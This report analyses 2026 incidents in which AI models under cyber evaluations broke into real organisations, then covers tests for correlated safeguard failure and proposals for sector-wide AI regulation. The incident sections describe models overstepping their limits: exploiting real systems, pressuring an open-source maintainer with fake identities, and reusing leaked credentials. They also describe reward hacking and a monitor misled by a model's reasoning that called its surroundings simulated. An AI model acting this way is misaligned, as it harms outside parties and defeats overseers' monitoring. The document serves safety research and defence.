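Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three Claude cases, and the company later found a fourth. Claude Opus 4.7 treated a real company as a fictional one with almost the same name, and took data from it in four runs. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system but stopped when it identified the system as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but a fault in the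 testing software prevented this, and the model eventually entered an outsider's machine.

The other developers' cases were similar. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models exploited a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Meta's Muse Spark exploited a vulnerability at another company, and a Meta spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Moon (2026) also attributed Gemini's entry into the three companies' systems to the testing partner's misconfiguration.

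The evidence for a common cause is strong here because the contractor, Irregular, confirms it. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes all the disclosures as the same underlying issue, which it traces to one scenario with an unlucky choice of company name. But the name explains only some of the cases. Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios, and only one of Google's three involved a matching name. The open connection better explains the whole group.

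The cause was also partly organisational. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company had checked every route to the internet before the tests began. Irregular now plans to agree in writing with its customers on each test's setup and assumptions.

The fault was hard to see even though it affected many tests. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a customer that ran 10,000 simulations would have had at least a 37 per cent chance of seeing no break-in. The logs were little help, because a model in a hacking test constantly produces suspicious activity.

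### A test with the internet left on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* therefore describes agents crossing a limit that existed only in their instructions, rather than escaping. Those instructions named the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the internet.

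In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff shut the tests down within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Such monitoring might have caught the behaviour days earlier.

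The seven models in AISI's figures took the same kind of test, so they can be compared in a way that the Irregular cases can't. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models had 44 runs in total and misbehaved in none. The open connection can't explain that difference by itself, so something about Mythos 5 probably contributed.

The runs were not fully independent, though. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. One company's model had made it easier for another's to misbehave, which did not require shared code or training data.

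### Which protections would have caught the intrusions

Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents. These included the "auto mode" filter, which normally checks each action Claude's coding agent proposes, and the offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards.

| Protection | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cyber filters | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
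| Auto mode filter | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 7%, probably too few | Denied 55% |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1%, a miss | Would have flagged it | Flagged about 50% during the attack |

The public filters did best, but they would also have blocked the tests, because they reacted to the opening instructions, which described a hacking exercise. Testers switch them off for this reason. Irregular's tests therefore ran with one outer barrier and the model's own judgement, which was the only safeguard left once the barrier was open.

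The auto mode filter and the offline monitor missed different incidents, so together they would have caught all three. This is encouraging, but three cases are too few to estimate a correlation. The offline monitor would probably have missed the incident with the research model too if the model's output had not mentioned the harm it was causing.

The monitor's failure on Mythos 5 is the clearest example in these incidents of an error spreading from one layer to another. Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor, which is based on Claude Opus 4.8, accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. A monitor from another developer might not have helped, since it would still have read the same misleading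 text.

Since the incidents, Anthropic has added monitors that can halt a test when a model probes its boundaries, and it reports that they catch these behaviours reliably. Because the monitors were introduced afterwards, their success on transcripts of those incidents is weaker evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar ones.

### When one protection decides the fate of a tier

Irregular and AISI had, in effect, the highest tier of access. The filters were off, so safety depended on who held the model and where it ran. The public and restricted versions of Anthropic's recent models are the same underlying model, so Anthropic relies much more on filters for the public tier. The safety of a whole tier can therefore depend on one safeguard. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it planned not to widely release models of that class until its filters were good enough.

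If a developer knows that its filters are weak and delays release, legitimate users have to wait. Relying on filters is more dangerous if nobody notices the weakness before release.

The weak point of a restricted tier is instead the set of organisations that can reach the model. In April, *Global AI Incident Tracker* (2026), an online digest of news reports, listed claims that users of the chat service Discord had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos. It mentioned a contractor and a vendor's preview environment, and noted that Anthropic was investigating. The digest is weak evidence, and its brief entries do not establish who gained access, what they did or which check failed.

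If the account is right, the users gained access through an organisation that Anthropic already trusted, so stricter vetting of new customers would not have stopped them. A restricted model also has fewer filters to limit what an intruder can do with it. The Irregular cases also involved a supplier with legitimate access to lightly protected models, but that resemblance is their only connection to this incident. Outside partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

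### Causes that could reach beyond one contractor

All three groups include blocked or impossible tasks. Some of OpenAI's agents had targets they could not exploit as instructed. Opus 4.7 and the research model looked elsewhere after failing to reach or break into their intended targets, and the Opus 4.6 version had accidentally cut itself off from its target. AISI had misconfigured some of its instructions, so agents wrongly believed no permitted solution existed.

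These were separate mistakes by separate organisations, so no single fix would have prevented them all. They may still have triggered the same tendency in different models to keep going when they should give up. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Hard tasks are common in hacking tests, so they would appear in many incidents even if difficulty didn't contribute to the misbehaviour, and some of AISI's agents misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

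Training could also be a shared cause. Models sometimes learn to exploit flaws in their training tasks to earn rewards without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic tested eight of its released models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack carried it out in 38 per cent of runs. So this kind of training can produce the behaviour, but the experiment can't show that OpenAI's models acquired it in the same way. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's training.

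Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but concluded that leaving out some training exercises that reward a model for accepting failure was a mistake and probably contributed. In simulated capture-the-flag tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 12 to 39 per cent for seven other Claude models. Those rates may be too high, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour and the models often recognised it as a simulation. But Mythos 5 was also responsible for the case Anthropic considers its most worrying and for 17 of the 19 actions in the AISI cases. The evidence that a weakness in Mythos 5 links the Irregular and AISI cases is therefore stronger than the evidence that a weakness common to every developer's models does.

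#### How much the contractor explains

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the Irregular cases are mainly about supplier management, because a single faulty test environment was behind what had looked like four separate losses of control. In July, Anthropic similarly described its own cases as closer to an operational failure than to a model failure.

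By September, Anthropic had changed its view. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 per cent of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only 1 per cent of its steps. Adding more evidence that the internet was real did not change the model's behaviour. It dropped its plan to publish the package on the real site only when a message stated outright that it was on the public internet.

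The developers may have made matters worse by telling the models that they had no internet access, which gave the models a reason to dismiss any sign that they had left the simulation. The same misunderstanding between companies therefore undid the network isolation and weakened the models' caution, the only other protection in place. The harm required the internet connection, but it also depended on how the models behaved, since they stayed within bounds in the great majority of runs.

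### Common cause or common search

Six sets of cases became public in about two months, but the events themselves were more spread out.

| Case | When it happened | How the developer or tester learned of it | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at Irregular | From January | Search of its own records | 30 July, fourth case in September |
| Google, at Irregular | May | Notice from Irregular in late July | 18 September |
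| OpenAI, at Irregular | Not published | Notice from Irregular on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta, at Irregular | Not published by Meta | Notice from Irregular in late July | 5 August |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | Not established; Hugging Face detected it independently | 21 July |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | AISI's security monitoring | 4 August |

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to begin its own search two days later. Anthropic identified three incidents within a day and notified Irregular on 27 July. By the end of the month, Irregular was informing other customers. The incidents therefore came to light together largely because people were searching for them, and four developers had incidents to find because they shared a contractor. If one incident had happened every month since January and nobody had looked until late July, a search would have found seven at once even though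 the rate had not risen.

Neither explanation covers the Hugging Face and AISI cases, which security teams detected at or near the time. They happened within three weeks of each other, but two events are too few to establish a trend. Some reports made the incidents look more alike than they were. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Guardian, counted the Hugging Face break-in among Irregular's cases, but OpenAI states that the break-in was separate from them.

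The public list may also be incomplete. In August, Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026). Google had seen no need to announce its cases because it believed the models had done no damage. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) responded to Meta's case by calling for federal disclosure requirements and other rules.

#### Data that would separate the explanations

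The most useful figures would be the date of every incident and the number of comparable tests run each month. If a fault in one environment was responsible, incidents should begin when the fault appeared and stop after its repair, for every customer that used the environment. If companies had instead started looking for incidents, the rate per test would stay roughly steady while the number of discoveries jumped.

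Calculating those rates requires counting the searches that found nothing as well as those that found something. Anthropic has published the size of its searches, and AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Without similar figures from Meta and Google, nobody can tell whether the difference between Meta's one case and Google's three comes from different models, different numbers of tests or different amounts of searching.

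Each test record would also need to list the contractor, scenario, network settings, active filters and model, and whether the task was solvable. An analyst could then compare tests that differ in only one of these. The evidence would point to the model if it misbehaved equally often in several contractors' environments, and to the environment if many models misbehaved there and hardly ever elsewhere.

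Evidence about training is harder to get. METR wants independent investigators to examine whether they can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Only the developers have the records for that, and investigators would need to compare records across companies to find a cause common to several developers.

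Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, but it left out some transcripts and so missed the fourth. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found all four again and nothing else as severe. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. By the same reasoning, Anthropic has probably found nearly all such incidents, but the method assumes that the two searches miss things independently. Both relied on AI to examine transcripts, so a kind of incident that Claude tends to overlook could be missing from both.

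## Tests that measure shared failure before deployment

Developers can look for shared weaknesses before an incident occurs by testing several safeguards or models together.

### The basic joint test

The tester chooses cases that every layer should stop, runs each case through each layer separately, and records whether the layer stopped it. The tester then compares the number of joint failures with the number expected if the layers failed independently.

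As an illustration, suppose a developer puts 1,000 dangerous requests to a model trained to refuse them and to a separate filter.

| | Filter fails | Filter works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fails | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Model works | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Independence predicts 0.05 × 0.04 × 1,000, or 2 joint failures, but there are 20. Rearranging the joint failure formula gives the correlation:

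correlation = (0.020 − 0.002) / √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 0.42

The highest correlation possible at these failure rates is about 0.89. The filter still stops 30 of the 50 requests that get past the model, but a developer who assumed independent failures would have expected it to stop 48.

Twenty joint failures are also a small sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 31 joint failures, which puts the correlation between roughly 0.2 and 0.7. This range is wide but rules out independence.

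Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would give the same joint failure rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint failure rate) / ln(geometric mean of the layers' failure rates)

In the illustration, the two layers are equivalent to about 1.26 independent layers. In Yang's tests of checks on AI agents' actions, two AI judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while a judge and fixed rules were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. An additional judge from another company, DeepSeek, overlapped with the other judges about as much as three judges from a single company did with one another. Changing the kind of safeguard therefore seems to help more than changing the vendor.

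Yang also tested whether the rules and the judges were independent, but could not establish that they were. For three of the four pairs, the sample was too small to show independence even if they had been perfectly independent.

### Controls that change the answer

The tester must decide in advance what counts as a failure. Judges in Yang's study could refer an action to a human instead of allowing or blocking it, and one judge did so for 47 of 560 dangerous actions. That judge missed 1.4 per cent of these actions if referrals count as successes, but 9.8 per cent if they count as failures. The choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. Counting referrals as successes makes sense only if someone will review them.

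A test also needs a control with no safeguard, because without one, safeguards that block nothing can appear to share a serious weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 800 adversarial prompts and found a correlation of 1 between two of them. The control showed that neither had blocked any prompts and both had passed on the unprotected model's answers.

Chance in the search for successful prompts also complicates these tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same automated search against the unprotected model three times, and the results had an average correlation of 0.62 between runs. When they ran it against each safeguard, pairs of safeguards that excluded the one strong classifier had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. None exceeded the 0.62 baseline by more than 0.03, which is well within the variation between runs. Most of the correlation arose because some harmful requests were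 easier to get answered than others. Adjusting for this removed 71 per cent of the correlation on the weakly protected model, but only 34 per cent on a better-protected one.

In two runs on the better-protected model, no pair of safeguards appeared to exceed the baseline. A third run changed the baseline enough that this conclusion no longer held, so one repetition is not enough.

Even if each safeguard has been tested separately, the complete system still needs to be tested by attacking it. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted the harmful requests that got past each of six safeguards separately, and predicted that 47 per cent would get past all six together. The actual figure was 57 per cent. The best single safeguard let through 65 per cent, so adding the other five reduced successful attacks by about 7 percentage points instead of the predicted 17.

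### Predicting shared failure from ordinary answers

A joint test works only if the layers fail often enough to compare. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for an earlier sign of shared failure in ordinary answers, which any user can collect. They estimated generative-process diversity, which is how much models differ in the processes that produce their answers. Outsiders usually can't observe those processes, so Tieman and Markou used data compression to infer the differences from the text.

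A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. The standard measure is:

distance = (size of both together − size of the smaller) / size of the larger

If two answers compress to 600 and 800 bytes separately and to 1,000 bytes together, their distance is 0.5. If they had no patterns in common, they would compress to 1,400 bytes together, and their distance would be 1.

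Tieman and Markou collected about 190,000 answers, 50 from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The distance between two answers depends partly on which characters they contain, regardless of order. To remove this effect, the researchers shuffled each answer 20 times, measured the distances between the shuffled versions, and subtracted the part of the original distance that the shuffled distances predicted. The remainder reflects how the models arrange their text. The uncorrected distance was slightly higher for models that failed together more, and the correction reversed this relationship.

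The researchers then tested whether the corrected distance predicted shared errors on ten separate benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and reasoning. Every model answered each question five times, so each pair of models produced up to 25 pairs of answers per question. Among answer pairs with at least one error, the researchers calculated how often both models gave the same wrong answer, and adjusted that rate for chance.

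A semantic baseline, included for comparison, measures how similar the answers are in meaning. The table shows how each measure related to shared errors across the 703 pairs of models. A negative number means that models that differed more shared fewer errors.

| Measure of difference | Rank correlation with shared errors, adjusted for capability | Also adjusted for the other measure |
|---|---|---|
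| Compression distance, corrected | −0.148 | −0.216 |
| Semantic distance | −0.019 | +0.160 |

The figure of −0.216 has a 95 per cent interval of −0.309 to −0.122, and the relationship was negative on all ten benchmarks. Pairs with the most similar patterns had an average shared-error score of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for pairs with the least similar patterns. Semantic distance made almost no difference, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139.

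The relationship is consistent but weak. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in rank that remains after the adjustments, and on six of the ten benchmarks the result was compatible with no relationship. The two measures are also closely related, so the contrast between them depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. A developer could use compression distance to shortlist models for a joint test, but not to show that two models fail independently.

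It also has limited use for safeguards. Tieman and Markou studied wrong answers to benchmark questions, which may have little to do with answering dangerous requests. And a filter that returns only "allow" or "block" produces no text to compress.

### Counting the inputs that defeat a pool of models

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposed a measure of how far a weakness extends across a whole pool of models, which pairwise comparisons don't show. The measure, systemic adversarial robustness, is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together defeat a chosen share of the pool, divided by the number of models. A low score means that a few inputs can defeat that share.

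Suppose two pools each contain ten models, and each model has at least one input that defeats it. In both pools, the most effective input defeats six models. In one pool, a second input defeats the other four, so defeating all ten takes two inputs and the score is 2/10, or 0.2. In the other pool, each of the remaining four models needs its own input, so defeating all ten takes five inputs and the score is 5/10, or 0.5. Testing the models individually would not distinguish the pools, and neither would counting how many models the best single input defeats.

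The score depends on the target. If the target were six models out of ten, both pools would score 0.1. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore calculate the score for several targets.

Finding the smallest set of inputs is impractical for large models. The researchers instead search for an input that defeats as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. This method can use more inputs than necessary or miss effective ones, so the pool may look more robust than it is.

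#### Effects of a shared teacher

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the measure on programs that recognise handwritten digits. Pools with more varied designs and training had higher scores. When the researchers trained 20 varied programs on labels from the same "teacher" program, the pool's score fell substantially, although each program was hardly any easier to defeat on its own.

They then studied distillation, in which developers train one language model on another's outputs. They trained two pools on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Claude Opus, and tested them on 100 harmful requests.

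| Pool | Inputs needed to defeat every model, originally | After DeepSeek-R1 training | After further Claude Opus training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

These averages show a shared weakness growing, but some of the decline may occur because training makes each model easier to defeat. Fewer inputs would then be needed even if the models had no more in common than before. In a pool of ten small models, however, systemic robustness fell by 15.0 per cent while individual robustness fell by 5.3 per cent, which suggests that this does not explain the whole decline. A comparison pool in which every model learned from a different teacher would help to show how much of the decline comes from sharing a teacher.

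Evaluators also need to report individual results beside the score, because a pool scores 1 either if every model needs its own input or if no set of inputs reaches the target. A pool of the second kind is much safer.

### Guidance for systems with several agents

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), from Australia's Gradient Institute, is a practical guide for organisations that run several AI agents and control all of them. It uses the term "monoculture collapse" for agents failing together because they run on the same or similar models. Testing agents in isolation can miss this kind of failure.

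Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose five fraud-detection agents are all variants of one model. Criminals invent a scheme that the model misreads, so all five agents approve the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. To look for such a blind spot, the researchers would give each agent the same transactions, including unfamiliar kinds of fraud. If the agents sometimes disagree about known frauds but unanimously approve new ones, they probably share a weakness.

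They also suggest measuring how similar the agents' answers are in meaning, but warn that differently worded answers can express the same idea. Tieman and Markou's results are a stronger reason for caution, since similarity in meaning barely predicted shared errors. Counting joint failures is more reliable when the tester knows the right answers, as in the fraud example.

Because simulations differ from real use, Reid and colleagues recommend multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If the test finds no joint failures, the result is zero whatever the factor. The tester could multiply the upper limit of the confidence interval instead. After 1,000 cases without a joint failure, that limit is about 0.3 per cent, so a safety factor of 3 would give 0.9 per cent.

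### What the tests require

| Test | Access | Cases | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic joint test | Every layer's decision on every case | Unfamiliar cases on which each layer sometimes fails | Several runs if the answers or the search for prompts involve chance |
| Generative-process diversity | Text answers | Ordinary open-ended prompts | 50 answers per prompt in the 2026 study |
| Systemic adversarial robustness | Permission to attack every model, and sometimes its next-word probabilities | Harmful requests that the models should refuse | A new search for each request and each pool |

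Lack of access is the main obstacle for outside testers. If a public filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, they can't tell whether the model would have refused it. Only the developer, or a tester with the developer's help, can switch off each layer in turn.

The choice of test cases can change the result. Yang's data included 129 dangerous actions from a collection that developers had used to tune the fixed rules. The rules and a judge never missed the same action, so these cases could not show which judge complemented the rules best. Yang also tested a collection from another team. Every layer missed more than half of those cases, and the rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence, though they had looked nearly independent on the main data. A developer who tests only on familiar cases may therefore underestimate how often the layers fail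 together.

### Testing across access tiers

To compare access tiers, a tester first needs requests that every tier should refuse, because an exploit that is dangerous to provide on a public tier may be legitimate work on a higher one. Requests that violate Anthropic's universal prohibitions, such as the one on extortion, would be suitable.

Suppose that of 1,000 prohibited requests, 100 succeed on a higher tier and 10 succeed on the public tier, and all 10 are among the 100. The correlation is only about 0.30, the maximum for such unequal success rates, so it is more useful to measure how often a request that succeeds on the higher tier also succeeds on the public tier. Here that rate is 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 100 for the whole set. Members who look for weaknesses on the higher tier could therefore find weaknesses in the public tier much faster.

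No published study appears to have made this comparison on a real product. OpenAI's completion rates with and without filters come closest, but they don't show how many requests the filters would block on their own. Anthropic's comparison of its tiers on ten cyber exercises gives totals but doesn't show which layer would have stopped each attempt.

A developer could run a drill to test the protections around an account, which prompts can't test. Staff would use a test account on each tier as if they had stolen it, and record which identity checks and monitors detect them.

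### How results go out of date

Individual failure rates can change quickly. When Yang repeated the tests with different model versions, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. Testing conditions also mattered. What was recorded as the same version of Claude Opus missed 48 actions in one collection and 72 in another. The overlap between safeguards was steadier. Two judges were still equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and a judge combined with the rules was still equivalent to about two. This is encouraging, but the tests covered only one set of rules and a handful of judges.

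An update can also raise the correlation without making the system less safe. In the 1,000-request example, suppose the developer retrains the model and eliminates 15 of the 30 failures that the filter already catches. The model's failures drop from 50 to 35 and the correlation rises from 0.42 to 0.52, but the same 20 requests still get past both layers. Yang saw this effect after adding rules for cloud services. Testers should therefore report the number of joint failures as well as the correlation.

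Even brief training can make a test result obsolete. In the pool of ten small models that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues studied, systemic robustness had dropped significantly after one-twentieth of a pass through the training data. Individual robustness dropped significantly only after about three times as much training, so routine tests of each model would have detected the change later.

Ghanem recommends measuring the correlation again whenever a developer changes the model, the vendor or the fine-tuning. He also recommends separate figures for each type of fault, because an AI system that checks code may catch another system's memory errors but share its mistakes about who has permission to do what. This advice is sound but requires a lot of testing. If the 20 joint failures in the illustration were spread evenly over four types of fault, each figure would be based on only five. A developer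 could rerun a fixed set of cases after every small update to detect large changes, and run a larger test with new cases for each new model or filter.

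## Proposed stress tests and safety buffers for the whole sector

A developer can test its own layers of protection together, but it cannot attack a competitor's unreleased models or read that competitor's incident records. Several developers can share a weakness that none discovers, even if each tests carefully. Bank regulation had a similar gap before 2008 because its main tools dealt with each bank's soundness separately. Regulators have since added macroprudential rules, which address risk across the sector, and several proposals from 2026 would adapt such rules to AI.

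### Bank rules adapted to AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) offers the most detailed design. The design adapts six mechanisms from Basel III, the international standards that national supervisors have applied to banks since the financial crisis.

| Bank rule | Purpose in banking | Mehta's version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital | Banks with riskier assets hold more capital | Riskier deployments get more testing, audits and restrictions |
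| Extra rules for systemically important banks | Banks whose failure would hurt others meet higher standards | The largest developers and computing providers meet the strictest standards, and small projects do little paperwork |
| Counter-cyclical buffers | Capital requirements rise during credit booms | Controls tighten when capabilities surge and relax in calmer periods |
| Public disclosure | Banks report their risks in a standard form | Developers publish their computing use, safety results and incident counts |
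| Living wills | Banks plan for their own orderly closure | Developers plan how to shut down or retire a dangerous model |
| Technical capacity at central banks | Supervisors can check banks' figures | Government experts can check developers' claims |

A bank's capital absorbs losses after loans go bad, whereas Mehta's buffers of extra testing, time and restrictions make a failure less likely but absorb no losses if one happens. Central banks can also lend to banks during a panic, and Mehta acknowledges that nobody could do anything equivalent once a misaligned AI system had spread. The AI rules would therefore have to rely almost entirely on preventing failures.

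The design covers only the models that developers use internally for research, testing and production. These are often more capable than released models, and fewer laws apply to them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test. The design does not yet cover customers' access tiers, though Mehta calls external releases a natural second phase.

### From finder to coordinator to defender

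Mehta argues that discovering a danger often doesn't lead anyone to act on it. As a remedy, Mehta proposes a fixed reporting route, adapted from an earlier proposal by the Federation of American Scientists.

A finder might be a developer's own evaluation team, a hired red team, an independent researcher or a government tester. Suppose a hired red team finds that an internal agent can copy itself to an outside server. The team sends a structured report describing where the developer uses the agent, the evidence, the security controls around the agent and its scores on three measures of risk. A government coordinator then judges how severe the problem is, how far the harm could spread and whether other developers have reported something similar.

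The coordinator would pass the report to a group of defenders, with separate groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group would agree in advance on its first steps, such as isolating a network or revoking access, so that nobody had to work out during an emergency who was responsible for them. Developers' staff could serve in rotation but would step aside from cases involving their own employer.

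For the United States, Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, receive the reports and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess them. Neither agency can currently require developers to report AI incidents, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot. It would receive reports only from companies that look for problems and choose to share them. Google, for example, saw no need to announce its models' break-ins.

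#### Abuse by the coordinator

Mehta warns that a government body with this much information could spy on developers' capabilities, demand backdoor access to their models, or punish companies that had fallen out of political favour. A later government could also make a voluntary reporting system compulsory. The proposed protections include legal limits on how officials may use the data, an oversight board with seats for developers and civil society, review by courts, and an expiry date for the scheme unless legislators renew it.

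These protections would help against an official who exceeds the law, but less against a government that can change it. Collecting less data is a stronger protection, because officials cannot misuse data they never receive. Mehta would keep model weights, user data and commercially sensitive details out of the reports. But the reports would still include evidence of successful attacks, and a coordinator that stored working attacks on every leading developer's systems would be a valuable target. One theft could expose all of them at once, creating the kind of common cause that the scheme is meant to detect. Mehta concedes that the protections only reduce the risk and calls this a first-class limitation of any design with a central coordinator.

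### The signal from two developers

The coordinator's main advantage is that it can compare reports from different companies. Under Mehta's design, it raises a correlation signal when, for example, the same class of jailbreak succeeds against systems from two or more developers within one reporting period, or when several developers cross a dangerous-capability threshold in the same period.

The coordinator would then look for connections between the companies. Mehta lists shared model designs and checkpoints (saved copies of a model), overlapping training data, common cloud providers, shared tests and agent software, common outside tools, and staff who move between developers. Bank supervisors look for similar links when they map which banks lend to each other or own the same assets. They spent decades building the reporting systems for this, and Mehta acknowledges that comparable measurements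 for AI do not yet exist.

The signal also needs a baseline, because two developers can have the same weakness by coincidence. Suppose a common type of jailbreak has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding against each of five developers during a reporting period. Even if the outcomes are independent, it will succeed against two or more of them 26 per cent of the time. If the chance for each developer is only 1 per cent, coincidence will trigger the signal about once in 1,000 periods. The signal is therefore strong evidence of a connection only for rare weaknesses. To know which weaknesses are rare, the coordinator would need reports of both failed and successful attacks.

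This hardly matters for urgent repairs, since each developer has a flaw to fix whether or not the two flaws share a cause. It matters more if the coordinator uses the signal to decide whether to tighten controls on everyone.

A public coordinator would be most useful where developers share a weakness but no single supplier knows all of them. In the incidents at Irregular, the contractor that tested models for four developers, a coordinator would have received nothing to compare before late July, because the developers had not yet found their cases. Irregular then notified other customers within days of hearing from Anthropic, so it was already doing part of the coordinator's job.

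### Three measures of risk

Mehta would use three measures to decide how strict a model's controls should be. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a pilot would have to set the real ones.

#### Compute at risk

The measure of how much damage a misaligned model could do, which Mehta calls Effective Compute-at-Risk, is:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train the model, adjusted for efficiency. Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1. An autonomy score of 1 means the model can act as independently as the most autonomous system in the sector, and a reach score of 1 means it affects as many users and systems as the most widely deployed one.

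In Mehta's example, about 400 researchers use a hypothetical Model X inside a large developer. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. It scores 0.70 for autonomy because it has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot release code by itself. It scores 0.15 for reach because it has few users, although production systems use some of the code it writes. Its compute at risk is:

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

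The coordinator would base the controls on the highest scores Model X could have, rather than on this figure, because the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do. Those scores are 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach, which give about 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the top tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. This would give developers a reason to disclose more, since secrecy would bring stricter controls.

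The incentive depends on which facts are missing. If the developer proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70 but left reach uncertain, the result would be 5.25 × 10²⁵ and the model would stay in the top tier. If it proved that reach was exactly 0.15 but left autonomy uncertain, the result would fall to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ and the model would leave the tier.

Scoring models against the most advanced system creates a problem for a measure of sector-wide risk. If that system became twice as autonomous, Model X's autonomy score would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its compute at risk would halve, even though Model X had not changed. If every model became twice as autonomous at the same time, all the scores would stay the same. The moving reference point, which Mehta regards as an advantage, could therefore hide the simultaneous increases that a macroprudential regulator needs to see.

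#### Weighted red-team hours

The second measure, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, is the total time experts have spent attacking the model, with each team's hours multiplied by a weight for independence and a weight for access. The access weight is 1 for full access to the model's internals, 0.7 for the ability to fine-tune it, and 0.2 for ordinary use through a programming interface.

Suppose an in-house team with weights of 0.5 for independence and 0.2 for access spends 1,000 hours testing a model. Its work counts as 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 100 hours. If fully independent testers with full access spend 200 hours, all 200 count, which is twice the in-house team's total.

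Model X's testers worked 1,680 hours, but these count as only 588, below the illustrative minimum of 1,000 for the top tier. Most of the hours came from an in-house team with an independence weight of 0.3. That team would need to work almost 1,400 more hours to reach the minimum, while fully independent testers with full access would need 412. The measure therefore rewards developers for opening their models to outside testers, which many have been reluctant to do.

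Adding up testing hours can overstate how much the testers have covered. If two teams try the same attacks, the second may learn little, just as a panel of similar AI judges provides less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Mehta recommends giving duplicated work less weight and using a pilot to determine how much less.

#### Alignment robustness score

The alignment robustness score ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Testers give the model hostile prompts and long tasks, and record whether it keeps refusing harmful requests, follows its policies and uses its tools with restraint. Model X scores 0.62, below the illustrative minimum of 0.75, because its refusals become less reliable during long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. Mehta does not specify how to combine these behaviours into one number.

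Because Model X falls short on all three measures, its developer would have to isolate it more strictly, stop it from writing to the production code until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. The model would also need more independent testing.

#### What the measures leave out

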